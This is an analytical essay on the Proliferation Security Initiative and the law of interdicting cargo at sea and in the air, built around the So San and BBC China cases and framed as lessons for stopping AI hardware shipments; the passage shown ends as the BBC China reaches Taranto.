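# The Proliferation Security Initiative, the 2003 BBC China seizure, and what they suggest for interdicting AI hardware

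## Who may stop and seize cargo in transit

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary coalition of states that have pledged to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and the materials for making either. President George W. Bush announced it on 31 May 2003. It began with eleven states, and by June 2018 it had 105 member countries plus the Holy See, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). The best-known seizure of its early months came in October 2003, when the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed uranium-centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

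Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing cargo in transit by sea, air or land. The PSI gave its members no new legal power to do this. The US National Academies made the general point in *The International Legal Framework* that informal arrangements of this kind create no new authority. What a member may do to a suspect shipment therefore depends on older rules, mostly those about where the cargo is and whose ship or aircraft is carrying it. The same rules would apply to any group of states that tried to stop AI hardware in transit (the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, and the servers that hold them).

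The main treaty covering the sea is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which has 172 parties. The United States has not joined, but it accepts the navigation provisions as a fair statement of existing law. The main treaty covering aircraft is the Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention.

To see how the rules work, suppose a container in transit holds precision-machined parts that could be used in an ordinary factory or a uranium-enrichment plant, and some government suspects they are for enrichment.

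### In port

The exporting state has the broadest power to stop cargo. On its own territory it may require a licence for any goods it chooses, and its customs officers can seize goods that lack one without anyone else's consent. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ahlström (2005) found few limits on this power beyond trade agreements and diplomatic immunity. But the officers need an export control to enforce, which is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods to certain buyers or countries without a licence. If the state has no such rule, the exporter has broken no law.

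If the container gets out and reaches a transshipment port, dockers move it to another ship. Transshipment is routine, but it can also hide a cargo's origin or destination. A foreign merchant ship that enters a port becomes subject to the port state's law. Local officers may board it, open the container and seize anything that breaks local law, without asking the ship's home country. Again, they need a breach, and they often find one in the paperwork.

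In June 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, that had called at an Indian port. The crew said they were carrying water-purification equipment to a company in Malta. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the officials could find no such company and that the 177 crates aboard held blueprints, manuals and parts. The goods were for ballistic missiles and were apparently on their way to Pakistan. India confiscated them because the ship had not declared them. According to Ahlström, the Indian authorities later made clear that they would not have seized a properly declared cargo, since the mere transit of war material to another country gave them no ground to do so.

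According to the Congressional Research Service, this approach is nicknamed the "broken tail-light scenario", after the police officer who uses a small fault to pull over a car for other reasons. It works best in port, but a port state can also act a short distance out to sea. Under the United Nations convention, a coastal state may act against an inbound ship to prevent a breach of its conditions of entry, and may make an arrest or investigate on a ship that has just left its internal waters.

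### Past a coast

A ship that passes a coast without calling there is much safer from seizure. A state is sovereign within its territorial sea, which may extend up to 12 nautical miles, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it. The United Nations convention defines passage as continuous and expeditious navigation, and treats it as innocent so long as it does not prejudice the "peace, good order or security" of the coastal state. Article 19 lists the activities that make passage non-innocent, including threatening force, weapons practice, spying, fishing, serious pollution and unloading goods against customs law. Carrying a dangerous cargo to another country is not on the list. The United States later wanted to stop ships because of their cargo, but in a 1989 joint statement with the Soviet Union it had taken the view that the list is complete and that a ship's cargo does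 not affect its right to pass.

Ahlström thinks a coastal state cannot outlaw carrying weapons parts through its waters, because its laws about passage may deal only with safe navigation or conserving marine life. The text of Article 21 is broader than this and also allows laws to prevent breaches of customs rules. But the customs clause probably does not help much, because goods that stay in the hold of a passing ship never enter the country. Article 24 also forbids discrimination against ships carrying cargo to, from or on behalf of any state, which rules out a law aimed at everything bound for one suspect country.

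Criminal law gives coastal states slightly more room to act. Under the United Nations convention, a coastal state should not board a passing ship to investigate a crime committed on it during the passage unless the consequences reach the coastal state, the crime disturbs its peace or the good order of its waters, the master or a diplomat of the ship's home country asks for help, or the case involves drug trafficking. A government might argue that a nuclear cargo disturbs its peace, but the exceptions mention drugs and not weapons.

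A coastal state has fewer powers further from shore. Up to 24 miles from the coast, it may enforce its customs laws, but only against breaches within its own territory or territorial sea. Up to 200 miles, it controls fish, oil and other natural resources, but ships may navigate much as they do on the open ocean. In straits that join two stretches of open sea, the states on either side may not suspend or hamper passage, so bordering a narrow strait does not automatically give a state the right to stop ships there.

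### On the high seas

On the high seas, the power to stop and search a ship rests mainly with its flag state, the country where it is registered. Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that country exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, except where treaties provide otherwise. A warship's crew that suspects a container must therefore ask the flag state for permission to search it. The flag state can agree, refuse, or send its own people to do the search.

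A ship may have little other connection to its flag state. Many countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships under what is known as a "flag of convenience". According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2018 more than 70% of commercial ships flew the flag of a country other than their owner's. The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but lets each state set its own conditions for registration. So a small country with no stake in the cargo often decides whether a foreign navy may board. Some of these countries later gave their consent in advance, by treaty.

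Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without consent only if it reasonably suspects that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or is concealing that it has the same nationality as the warship. Suspicion that the ship is carrying nuclear weapons is not one of the grounds.

Statelessness is the most important ground for interdicting suspect cargo. A ship with no nationality has no flag state to object on its behalf, and one that switches between two flags as it suits may lose the protection of both. The Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction Counterproliferation*, a legal report of October 2003, interprets the law as allowing any warship to seize a stateless merchant ship. It cites *United States v. Cortes*, in which an American appeals court upheld the Coast Guard's seizure of an unregistered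 vessel carrying marijuana. The case is weaker support for seizing cargo that no law forbids.

Consent can also come from the ship's master or owner. Allen's *Limits on the Use of Force in Maritime Operations* sets out eight legal frameworks for an interception at sea, the first of which is consent by the flag state, the coastal state or the master. The master can let a search party aboard, but the flag state keeps jurisdiction over the ship, so it is doubtful that the master can also consent to seizure of the cargo. The owner can help more by ordering the ship into a friendly port, as the owner of the BBC China did. This moves the container from the sea, where outsiders have the least authority over it, to a place where the local state has nearly full authority.

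Governments have sometimes claimed a right to stop ships without anyone's consent. In the late 1950s and 1960s, France stopped ships it suspected of carrying arms to Algeria and cited self-defence, but the flag states protested strongly. Israel made the same argument in January 2002 when it seized the freighter Karine A, which was carrying conventional weapons, in the Red Sea. Self-defence traditionally requires an imminent attack, so the argument is hard to apply to parts for a weapon that may be years from completion. The UN Security Council can also authorise interdiction, as it later did in its sanctions on North Korea.

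### In the air and at a fuel stop

In principle, the container is easier to stop in the air than at sea, because aircraft have no general right of innocent passage. Each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea. Scheduled airlines need its permission to cross. An unscheduled civil flight may cross without permission, but must land if the state requires it. As the Congressional Research Service explains, no aircraft may carry munitions over a country without that country's permission, and the country may restrict other cargo for reasons of public order and safety if it treats all nationalities alike.

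A state has few ways to deal with a pilot who ignores an order to land. In 1984, after a Soviet warplane had shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007, states agreed to an amendment to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Ahlström found little public information about interceptions of civil aircraft over dual-use cargo, and expected most seizures of air freight to happen at customs, before take-off. Over the high seas, there is no state below to order an aircraft to land.

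Once an aircraft lands to refuel, the local authorities can check its cargo manifest, open the container and seize whatever breaks their law, much as they could with a ship in port. The country that registered the aircraft cannot veto this. A sender who knows this will look for an aircraft with enough range to skip the stop, or for an airport where the authorities don't inspect cargo.

### Government ships and aircraft

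A government can protect cargo from seizure at sea by carrying it on a warship or on another ship that it uses only for non-commercial service. On the high seas, these ships have complete immunity from every country but their own. Even in a foreign port, police may board a warship only with its commander's permission. A state-owned freighter on a commercial voyage has no such protection, because immunity for government ships other than warships depends on how the ship is being used.

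Military, customs and police aircraft count as state aircraft, and under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* they need another country's permission to fly over it or land there. Even if that country grants permission, its officials may not board a military aircraft without the commander's consent.

In July 2002 a Pakistani air force C-130 landed in North Korea. That November the New York Times, as relayed by Zee News, reported that American spy satellites had recorded the visit and that the plane had taken on ballistic-missile parts, as part of a barter in which Pakistan supplied centrifuge designs and machinery. In Rediff's *Pak denies its plane delivered nuclear equipment to N Korea* (2004), a Pakistani Foreign Office spokesman admitted the flight but said the plane had picked up only SA-16 shoulder-fired missiles and had carried no nuclear technology. Whatever the cargo was,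 no other state could lawfully have intercepted the plane, and the Congressional Research Service cites the flight as an example of a key gap in the PSI. Countries along the route could have refused it their airspace if they had known enough beforehand and had wanted to.

### Boarding, searching and seizing

Boarding, searching and seizing are separate powers, and a state can easily have one without the next. Boarding means putting officers on the ship, perhaps only to read its papers. Searching means opening the cargo. Seizing means taking the cargo by force, which a state can do only if somebody has broken a law and the state has the authority to enforce that law on that particular ship.

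Article 110 of the United Nations convention lets a warship send a boat under an officer to check a suspect ship's right to its flag. If doubt remains after the papers are checked, the officer may examine the ship further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss. The article does not authorise seizure. Other articles let states seize pirate ships and the equipment of unauthorised broadcasters, but none covers weapons parts. The Congressional Research Service concluded that even a flag state's consent to a search would give no clear authority to seize any weapons materials found. The flag state can separately consent to seizure.

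A warship that meets a ship with no flag or markings may board it on suspicion that it is stateless, and may search it if the papers do not settle the question. Suppose the search turns up the container, but also proof that the ship has a valid registration. The flag state then has jurisdiction, but it may have no ground to hold the cargo if the sale was legal where the seller made it and the buyer has never promised to forgo such goods. The cargo could then lawfully continue to its destination, roughly as happened in December 2002, when the United States released the So San, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen.

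### Dual-use goods and the law in 2002

A navy cannot seize such a cargo as contraband in peacetime. In international law, contraband means goods bound for the enemy that a state at war may take from neutral ships. Ahlström adds that the old definition, which goes back to a declaration of 1909, is "hopelessly outdated". The Congressional Research Service was more confident that weapons of mass destruction and the goods for making them would qualify during an actual war.

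A further difficulty is that the container holds dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all protect trade in such goods for peaceful purposes. Whether the parts are lawful therefore depends on what the buyer intends to do with them, which an officer searching the ship can't see. Several groups of supplier states publish shared control lists of sensitive items, which give some help. But the groups drew up those lists to decide which exports need a licence, and an item's presence on one does not make it illegal to own or carry.

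In 2002 these supplier groups were voluntary and non-binding, and their rules took effect only through members' national laws. States outside the treaties could trade freely with each other, and enforcement was weak even among treaty members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required international safeguards on nuclear exports but set no penalty for a breach, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention went furthest by requiring members to criminalize violations in their own laws and give each other legal help. None of the three treaties made carrying weapons-related cargo an international crime like piracy or the slave trade, for which a foreign warship could stop a ship. None of them covered ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and a state outside the supplier groups could sell these to any willing government without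 breaking an international rule.

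## The So San boarding of 2002 and the founding of the PSI

North Korea made such a sale to Yemen, and in late 2002 it shipped the missiles on the freighter So San. Neither country belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the supplier group for missile technology. American intelligence tracked the ship from North Korea. In *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), the White House spokesman said officials had believed the ship was carrying weapons and had known it was going to the Middle East, but not exactly where. Fleischer suggested that they did not ask North Korea or Yemen because anyone with something to hide was unlikely to have "fessed up".

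### The boarding

The United States asked Spain to stop the ship. At the time, Spain commanded Combined Task Force 150, a multinational naval patrol that was watching the Indian Ocean and nearby waters for terrorists. Koch (2012) points out in *Proliferation Security Initiative* that this meant using a counter-terrorism patrol to stop a weapons shipment.

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra intercepted the So San in the Arabian Sea, about 600 miles from Yemen. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the freighter would not identify itself and tried to get away, even after the frigate fired three warning shots. Spanish sharpshooters shot at the ship's cables to clear the way for a helicopter, and commandos came down onto the deck by rope. Nobody was hurt. The manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement. Under the sacks, the boarding party found 15 Scud missiles, 15 conventional warheads,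 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket fuel and about 85 drums of other chemicals. Spain handed the ship over to the US Navy, which escorted it towards the American base on Diego Garcia.

Accounts differ on the date of the boarding and the number of missiles. Ahlström gives 9 December, as does Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, while Kirgis's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas* (2002) gives 10 December. Belcher's *The Proliferation Security Initiative: Lessons for Using Nonbinding Agreements* (2011) gives November and counts only twelve missiles. The figure of 15 is more reliable, since Spain's defence minister gave it two days after the boarding, according to VOA's *Spain Gives Details of Sosan Capture* (2002).

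The disagreement about the flag matters more, because the right to board depended on the flag. Ahlström says the So San was registered in Cambodia and that sources differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. Spanish and American officials said it flew no flag, and a State Department spokesman added that someone had obscured its name and signs of its nationality. If the ship was openly flying Cambodia's flag, Spain should have asked Cambodia before boarding.

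Yemen then protested that the missiles belonged to its army and that it had ordered them long before. Yet Yemen had told the United States in 2001, and again in August 2002, that it would stop buying North Korean missiles. Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to Yemen's leaders by telephone, and on 11 December the United States let the ship go. The missiles reached Yemen three days later. The release perplexed Spanish officials, who apparently thought the false manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded an apology and compensation.

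### Why the United States let the ship go

The White House gave a legal reason for releasing the ship. Fleischer said the United States had authority to stop and search it but "no clear authority to seize" the missiles, and that no rule of international law prohibited Yemen from accepting them. Kirgis, an American law professor who published an analysis the next day, largely agreed. He thought the boarding was lawful because the ship had no visible nationality, but the shipment did not seem to violate any treaty obligation of North Korea's. He also thought a claim that the missiles were contraband would have been weak.

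Powell put more emphasis on relations with Yemen than on the law. In a speech that day, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Powell Explains Decision to Allow Missile Delivery to Yemen* (2002), he first said that the missiles were going to "a country that we have good relations with" and that Yemen's president had assured him they were for defence, would go nowhere else and were the last shipment under an old order. He brought up the law only after this. He also described the sale as "out in the open", which is hard to reconcile with the missiles being under sacks of cement. According to VOA, when reporters asked about this, officials would say only that North Korea was responsible for how the cargo travelled.

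Some administration officials did not believe the legal reason for the release. Belcher reports that John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, and others insisted that the United States could lawfully have seized the missiles and had let them go because it valued Yemen's help against terrorism. Bolton argued that the ship had violated its obligations as a commercial vessel. An article in National Review (2003) also described the release as puzzling and treated the lack of a legal basis as an assumption.

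Both reasons probably played a part. The law was doubtful, but Fleischer himself said that it "would have been a different matter" if the missiles had been going to a rogue regime. The law was different for Iraq, which was under a UN arms embargo, but an unfriendly government under no embargo would have been in the same legal position as Yemen. The United States had little reason to test a doubtful legal claim against a government whose help it wanted against al-Qaeda and, as Kirgis notes, in a possible war with Iraq. It had already waived sanctions on Yemen that August, partly because of Yemen's help against terrorism.

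### Why officials chose a pledge

The release was more embarrassing because on 10 December the White House had published a new strategy against weapons of mass destruction, which described interdiction as a critical part of American policy. According to *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Model for Future International Collaboration* (Joseph, Koch and colleagues, 2009), a committee under the National Security Council staff studied what had gone wrong and proposed rules for future interdictions at sea, and the White House then decided that the subject deserved a presidential initiative. The paper's authors include former officials who helped create the PSI, so they know the events well but have a stake in its reputation.

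Belcher, who interviewed officials and drew on Bolton's memoir, writes that one option they had was to start boarding suspect ships on the high seas without the flag state's consent. Custom is a source of international law, so if enough states came to accept such boardings, they might eventually become lawful. Bolton apparently liked this idea. But until the custom took hold, other countries could accuse the United States of acts of war.

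Officials could also have tried to amend a treaty to make suspected weapons trafficking a ground for boarding. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had taken decades to negotiate, and reopening one article might have led governments to reopen others. The United States was not a member and had little influence over changes. Amending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looked just as slow, and there was little sign that other members would agree.

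A more modest plan was a new treaty requiring its members to use their existing powers and tighten their own laws. A treaty would have had more legitimacy and been a more credible commitment, but it could have taken years, and the parties might have weakened the text to satisfy the most reluctant among them. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies were frequently reporting suspicious shipments, and the United States was worried about North Korea and Iran.

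So officials settled on a political pledge. Governments could agree on one quickly, and might promise more because it was not legally binding. Ahlström suggests that the founders may also have wanted to avoid waiting for their parliaments to approve a treaty. But a state could ignore the pledge when it was inconvenient, leave the work to others or drop out. American officials knew this and tried to reduce the risk by choosing carefully whom to invite.

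### From Krakow to Paris

American officials approached the United Kingdom and Australia first. Both had supported the United States over Iraq, and each could recruit other countries in its region. France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain followed, bringing the number of founding members to eleven, including the United States.

The Americans deliberately left out Russia and China, although both had nuclear weapons and China was close to North Korea. Belcher explains that cooperation with Russia on nuclear terrorism had stalled. China was sensitive about the South China Sea, and a failed American interdiction in 1993 had strained relations. The United States was also sanctioning Chinese firms for trading with North Korea, and its officials thought China might sign and then cheat. Bolton wanted a strong text before a long list of members, and didn't want the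 text to be "wishy-washy or watered down".

President Bush announced the initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003, before anyone had written its rules. He said that when weapons of mass destruction or their components were in transit, "we must have the means and authority to seize them", and that the United States and its allies were working on new agreements to search planes and ships. He did not say which cargoes would count as suspect or where searches would take place. A former official told Belcher that the PSI was a "bluff" at this stage. The announcement was meant to frighten off smugglers immediately, and officials would work out the details later.

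The founders first met in Madrid on 12 June and agreed to look at what their existing laws allowed. In Brisbane in July they discussed sharing information and holding exercises, and said that anything they did would be consistent with existing domestic and international law. Bush had spoken in Krakow of acquiring authority, but within six weeks the members had retreated to discussing how to use the authority they had. Bolton apparently still wanted to allow boarding on the high seas without consent, but many of the partners and some American officials vehemently opposed this.

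By the third meeting, in Paris on 3 and 4 September, the text of the principles was still not final. France wanted more references to international law and more time. Bolton replied that the members could easily change a non-binding text later, although he never intended to let them. He reminded the delegates that their heads of government had already agreed to the idea. Finally, he told them he would announce the principles as they stood and any country that disliked them could leave, but no country left.

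### What the Statement asks of a state

The result was the Statement of Interdiction Principles, a text of about a page and a half that a state endorses to join the PSI. It has a preamble and four numbered paragraphs, and Ahlström reprints it in full.

Members promise in paragraph 1 to take "effective measures", alone or together, to interdict weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems and related materials on their way to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". Each member decides which measures are effective. Members also promise in paragraph 2 to share information quickly, keep each other's secrets, devote "appropriate resources" to interdiction and coordinate their efforts, but the paragraph sets no minimum for any of these.

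In paragraph 3, members pledge to review their national laws and "work to strengthen" them where necessary, and to do the same for international law. A government that finds a gap in its export controls must therefore try to close it, but it does not break the pledge if its parliament refuses.

Paragraph 4 lists specific actions, all subject to national and international law. In clause (a), members agree not to carry such cargoes for states or groups of concern, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. A government can easily honour the first commitment, but the second usually requires a domestic law that binds private companies. Ahlström points out that such a law needs a more exact definition of "related materials" than the Statement gives.

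Clauses (b) and (c) deal with a member's own ships. Under (b), a member will board and search a ship flying its flag if it reasonably suspects the ship is carrying such a cargo, and will seize what it finds. This applies in its own waters and beyond any other country's territorial sea. The member may act on its own initiative or when another state shows good cause. This is one of the firmer promises, but a flag state already had the power to do it. Under (c), a member will "seriously consider" letting other states board its ships and seize such cargoes, but it can still refuse. The United States later signed separate boarding treaties with some flag states to get firmer commitments.

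Under clause (d), members will take "appropriate actions" to stop and search suspect ships in their internal waters, territorial seas and contiguous zones (the customs belt out to 24 miles), and to seize the cargo. They will also enforce conditions on suspect ships entering or leaving their ports, for example by requiring a search before entry. The port powers are well established. The promise to stop ships that are only passing through is harder to reconcile with the right of innocent passage, and Ahlström thought it could conflict with the law of the sea. The clause doesn't mention the high seas, which he thought might mean the founders knew their legal authority there was too weak.

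Under clause (e), a member promises either to require a suspect aircraft crossing its airspace to land for inspection, and to seize any such cargo, or to refuse the aircraft passage in advance. Refusing passage is much easier than forcing a plane down, but the cargo can then take another route.

Under clause (f), if smugglers transship cargo through a member's ports or airfields, the member will inspect any ship or aircraft it reasonably suspects and seize the cargo. The clause omits the qualifiers "seriously consider" and "appropriate", and it applies where a state's powers are strongest. It may therefore place the heaviest burden on countries with busy ports.

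If the Statement had existed in December 2002, it would not have given Spain or the United States any more right to keep the So San's missiles. It might have helped earlier in the voyage, if the ship had called at a member's port and that country's law allowed officers to seize undeclared missiles.

The Statement names no target countries. The founders discussed a list, and everyone understood that North Korea and Iran were the main targets. But the discussion became slow and politically difficult, and officials thought it foolish to limit themselves to two countries. They also could not list private dealers they did not yet know about. The text therefore defines actors of concern as those that "the PSI participants involved" decide to target for developing, acquiring or trading in weapons of mass destruction. In practice, the few states carrying out an interdiction choose the target.

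The PSI's founders also considered naming goods, and could have copied the supplier groups' control lists, but they chose a general description to stay flexible. Ahlström objected that the definition of a target does not depend on whether the target has broken any treaty. Read literally, the definition would also cover some of the founders, because they had nuclear weapons.

### Experts and exercises

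The PSI's members call it "an activity not an organization". It has no secretariat, governing body or procedure for approving interdictions, and two members can carry one out without telling the rest.

At first the eleven founders set policy as an informal Core Group, which Canada, Norway and Singapore joined by early 2004. Some newer PSI members resented their second-class status, but a larger group would have struggled to make decisions. The Core Group met for the last time in March 2004. At that meeting, participants suggested that each new member, after endorsing the Statement, report on its legal powers, name a contact for urgent requests, identify ships or other assets it could offer, and consider signing a boarding agreement.

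Since then, the Operational Experts Group has done most of the regular work. It began in Brisbane as a working group of about 40 officials, nearly all from defence ministries, and had 20 member states by 2009. These were the eleven founders plus Argentina, Canada, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand, Norway, Russia, Singapore and Turkey. The experts plan exercises, compare legal powers, share intelligence and review past successes and failures. After Bush called in February 2004 for more police work against smuggling networks, the group added sessions for intelligence and law-enforcement officials.

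Because the political meetings had become rare and largely ceremonial, governments also began to discuss policy in the experts' group, and foreign ministries took over about half the delegations. Joseph, Koch and colleagues found that some officials thought the change tied operations more closely to policy, while others complained that diplomats could not call on ships and troops as defence officials could. Some of those who would have to carry out interdictions told Belcher that they wanted clearer political direction because they feared a boarding might set off a crisis.

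The first exercise took place off Australia about a week after the Paris meeting, and its organisers meant it as a signal to North Korea. Members had held 37 exercises by mid-2009, mostly at sea. In a live exercise, crews track and board a ship with a mock cargo. In a command-post exercise, officials practise passing on intelligence and deciding who should act. The number of exercises fell from nine in 2004 to five in 2008. Joseph, Koch and colleagues attributed the decline to fading enthusiasm, tighter budgets or the growing role of foreign ministries, but countries that had joined later were leading more of the exercises.

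### Early objections

Many governments and scholars at first doubted that the PSI was legal. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned of greater international instability if the United States succeeded in including a right of pre-emptive self-defence in the scheme. The Statement includes no such right. China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia also questioned the PSI's legality, and Russia and China worried that it would in effect become a blockade of North Korea. North Korea said it would treat any PSI action against it as an act of war.

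Supporters answered that members had promised to stay within existing law. This is a good reply to the charge that the Statement authorises illegal boardings, but other worries remained. The text refers to "relevant" international law, and Ahlström noted that outsiders might suspect members of deciding for themselves which law was relevant. Indonesia feared that the United States would check ships in Indonesian waters. Nothing in the Statement allows that, since clause (d) covers what a coastal state does in its own waters. Indonesia and Malaysia also pointed out that the United States had not ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Belcher thought this damaged American assurances enough that she recommended ratification. She argued that if the two countries still stayed out of the PSI afterwards, it would be clear that the law had not been their real objection.

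Critics questioned the PSI's legitimacy because the United States had gathered its friends, written the rules and presented them to everyone else as finished. Belcher's account confirms that this is roughly what happened, but she defends it on the grounds that a small group of like-minded states could agree quickly on a stronger text, which others were free to join. The founders also cited a 1992 statement by the president of the UN Security Council that called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace. The statement carried political weight but, as Ahlström explains, gave nobody legal authority to stop a ship.

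In 2004 the United States proposed including that authority in a binding Security Council resolution, but dropped the proposal after resistance, notably from China. The resolution that passed, number 1540, calls on states to cooperate against trafficking, but only in ways consistent with international law. Later that year a UN panel on security threats recommended encouraging all states to join the PSI. Russia had already joined on 31 May, a year after the Krakow speech, saying that its contribution would take into account whether the PSI's actions were compatible with international law.

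## The seizure of the BBC China's cargo in October 2003

A month after the Paris meeting, four of the PSI's founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy) stopped a cargo of uranium-centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Unlike the So San's missiles, these parts never reached the buyer. A smuggling network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, which Libya agreed to give up that December.

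### Khan's network and the tip

Khan built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's enrichment programme and later used it to sell nuclear technology abroad. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, he had already sold to Iran and North Korea. Libya's order was much larger, for a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges. The network also supplied Libya with uranium hexafluoride to feed the centrifuges and a design for a nuclear weapon.

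Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of the order. Many of the details come from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which draws on factory records and what Tahir told investigators. Tahir said Libya first approached Khan in 1997 and described the network as a loose group of middlemen with no real hierarchy. The police were defending a Malaysian company, so their figures are more useful than their conclusions about who was to blame.

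The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had spent years infiltrating Khan's network. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, Tobey (2017) draws on interviews with nine former officials from the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. He describes a dilemma over when to act, since a seizure would stop one shipment but warn Khan that he was being watched. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wanted to wait until he could remove the network "both root and branch", even though Khan might deliver more equipment in the meantime.

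Neither government has officially named its source. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a specialist blog, compared published accounts and concluded that it was probably Urs Tinner, a consultant who supervised production of the parts in Malaysia. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) instead reported that IAEA officials believed the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had told the Americans about the shipment himself, as a sign of good faith. That is hard to reconcile with Tobey's account of a meeting on 7 October, just after the seizure. When a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence, they said that the people who arranged the shipment had known nothing of Libya's secret disarmament talks with the two governments.

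### From the factory to Dubai

The parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. Its parent company served the oil industry, and Tahir described his order, worth about 13 million ringgit, as parts for oil and gas equipment. Tinner joined as a full-time consultant in April 2002. Staff told the police that whenever they finished a component, he took back the drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer. The staff believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

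SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and machined it into parts. It sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The BBC China later carried parts from the fourth.

As the exporting country, Malaysia was in the best position to stop the parts, but it had no export control that covered them. The Royal Malaysia Police found nothing in the Atomic Energy Licensing Act that applied, and Malaysia had not yet signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would have required it to report more of its nuclear-related trade. The CIA and MI6 did not ask the police for help until 10 November, five weeks after the seizure. Asking earlier could have exposed the operation, and the police, by their reading of the law, would have had no grounds to hold the goods.

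According to American officials, whose account OODA Loop (2004) reproduced, workers in Malaysia loaded five large containers of parts onto a ship in August 2003. Spy satellites followed the shipment to Dubai, where somebody relabelled the goods "used machinery" and moved them to the BBC China.

Other accounts begin in September. In HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003), American officials dated the discovery to late September, while CBS News' *U.S. Nabbed Libya Nuke Parts* put it before the ship left the Gulf. Most likely, the agencies had been following the containers since August and learned in September which ship would take them on to Libya.

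Officers in Dubai could also have opened the containers, but the American officials who described the operation did not mention asking them to. A request might not have worked, since the free-trade zones that Khan's network used were unregulated, according to RUSI. A search might also have warned Tahir, who was based in Dubai.

### Which flag the ship flew

Accounts of the operation differ on the ship's nationality. VOA's *US Says Libyan-Bound Nuclear Equipment Seized* (2003) called the BBC China German-registered, and Tobey and RUSI call it German-flagged. CBS News and Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005) called it only German-owned.

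The ship was registered in Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an open registry. A U.S. Naval Institute article (2004) and shipping records both give this flag, and the article also names the German company behind the ship, BBC Chartering & Logistic. Writers who called the ship German-flagged probably assumed that its flag matched its owner's nationality.

Boarding the ship at sea would have required the consent of its flag state. If the ship had been German-flagged, Germany could have sent its own officers aboard or allowed the Americans to board, and it had just promised in Paris to search its own ships on reasonable suspicion. But the ship was registered in Antigua and Barbuda, so that promise did not apply. Tobey writes that the ship was brought to Taranto with Germany's consent. Germany's influence, however, was over the company, and its consent could not legally have authorised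 a boarding at sea.

No public account mentions a request to Antigua and Barbuda, the ship's flag state, for permission to board. No request was necessary, because nobody boarded the ship until it was in an Italian port.

Going through owners could also reach many more ships than going through flag states. The U.S. Naval Institute article used July 2003 figures for the world's 20 largest merchant fleets. Counted by ownership, seven of those fleets belonged to PSI members and had 11,893 ships, or 41.5% of the world total. Counted by flag, only five belonged to members, with 3,261 ships, even with the Marshall Islands register added to the American total.

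### The order to divert

American and British intelligence officers told their German counterparts about the cargo, and the German authorities contacted BBC Chartering. The company ordered the ship to Italy. By then it had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet.

The legal basis for this step was the owner's control of its own ship. A company that diverts a ship may be liable to customers whose cargo arrives late or not at all, but Tahir was unlikely to sue over smuggled centrifuge parts. American officials described the company as "extremely cooperative", and none mentioned a legal order requiring its help.

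If the company had refused, the governments would have had less than two days to get permission from Antigua and Barbuda and put a boarding party on the ship. Their other options would have been to board without permission or let the ship go. The U.S. Naval Institute article uses this point to argue that PSI members must be willing to use their navies against ships from countries that will not cooperate. The article is right that an owner in Libya or North Korea would probably not have turned the ship around. But the case does little to support the argument for naval force, because the company cooperated after a telephone call.

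The US Navy's role is unclear. VOA reported a "U.S.-led naval operation", and DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) reported that an American warship escorted the BBC China to port. CBS News, RUSI and the U.S. Naval Institute describe the diversion without mentioning an escort. An escort would have needed no special legal authority, since a warship may follow a merchant ship on the high seas as long as it does not interfere. It might have discouraged the captain from changing his mind, but the company had already ordered him to go to Italy. Spain had used far more force against the So San, but that ship's cargo still went to Yemen.

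### Unloading at Taranto

The BBC China made its unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October 2003, according to the Malaysian police and RUSI. Tobey gives 3 October, perhaps because he was counting from the diversion.

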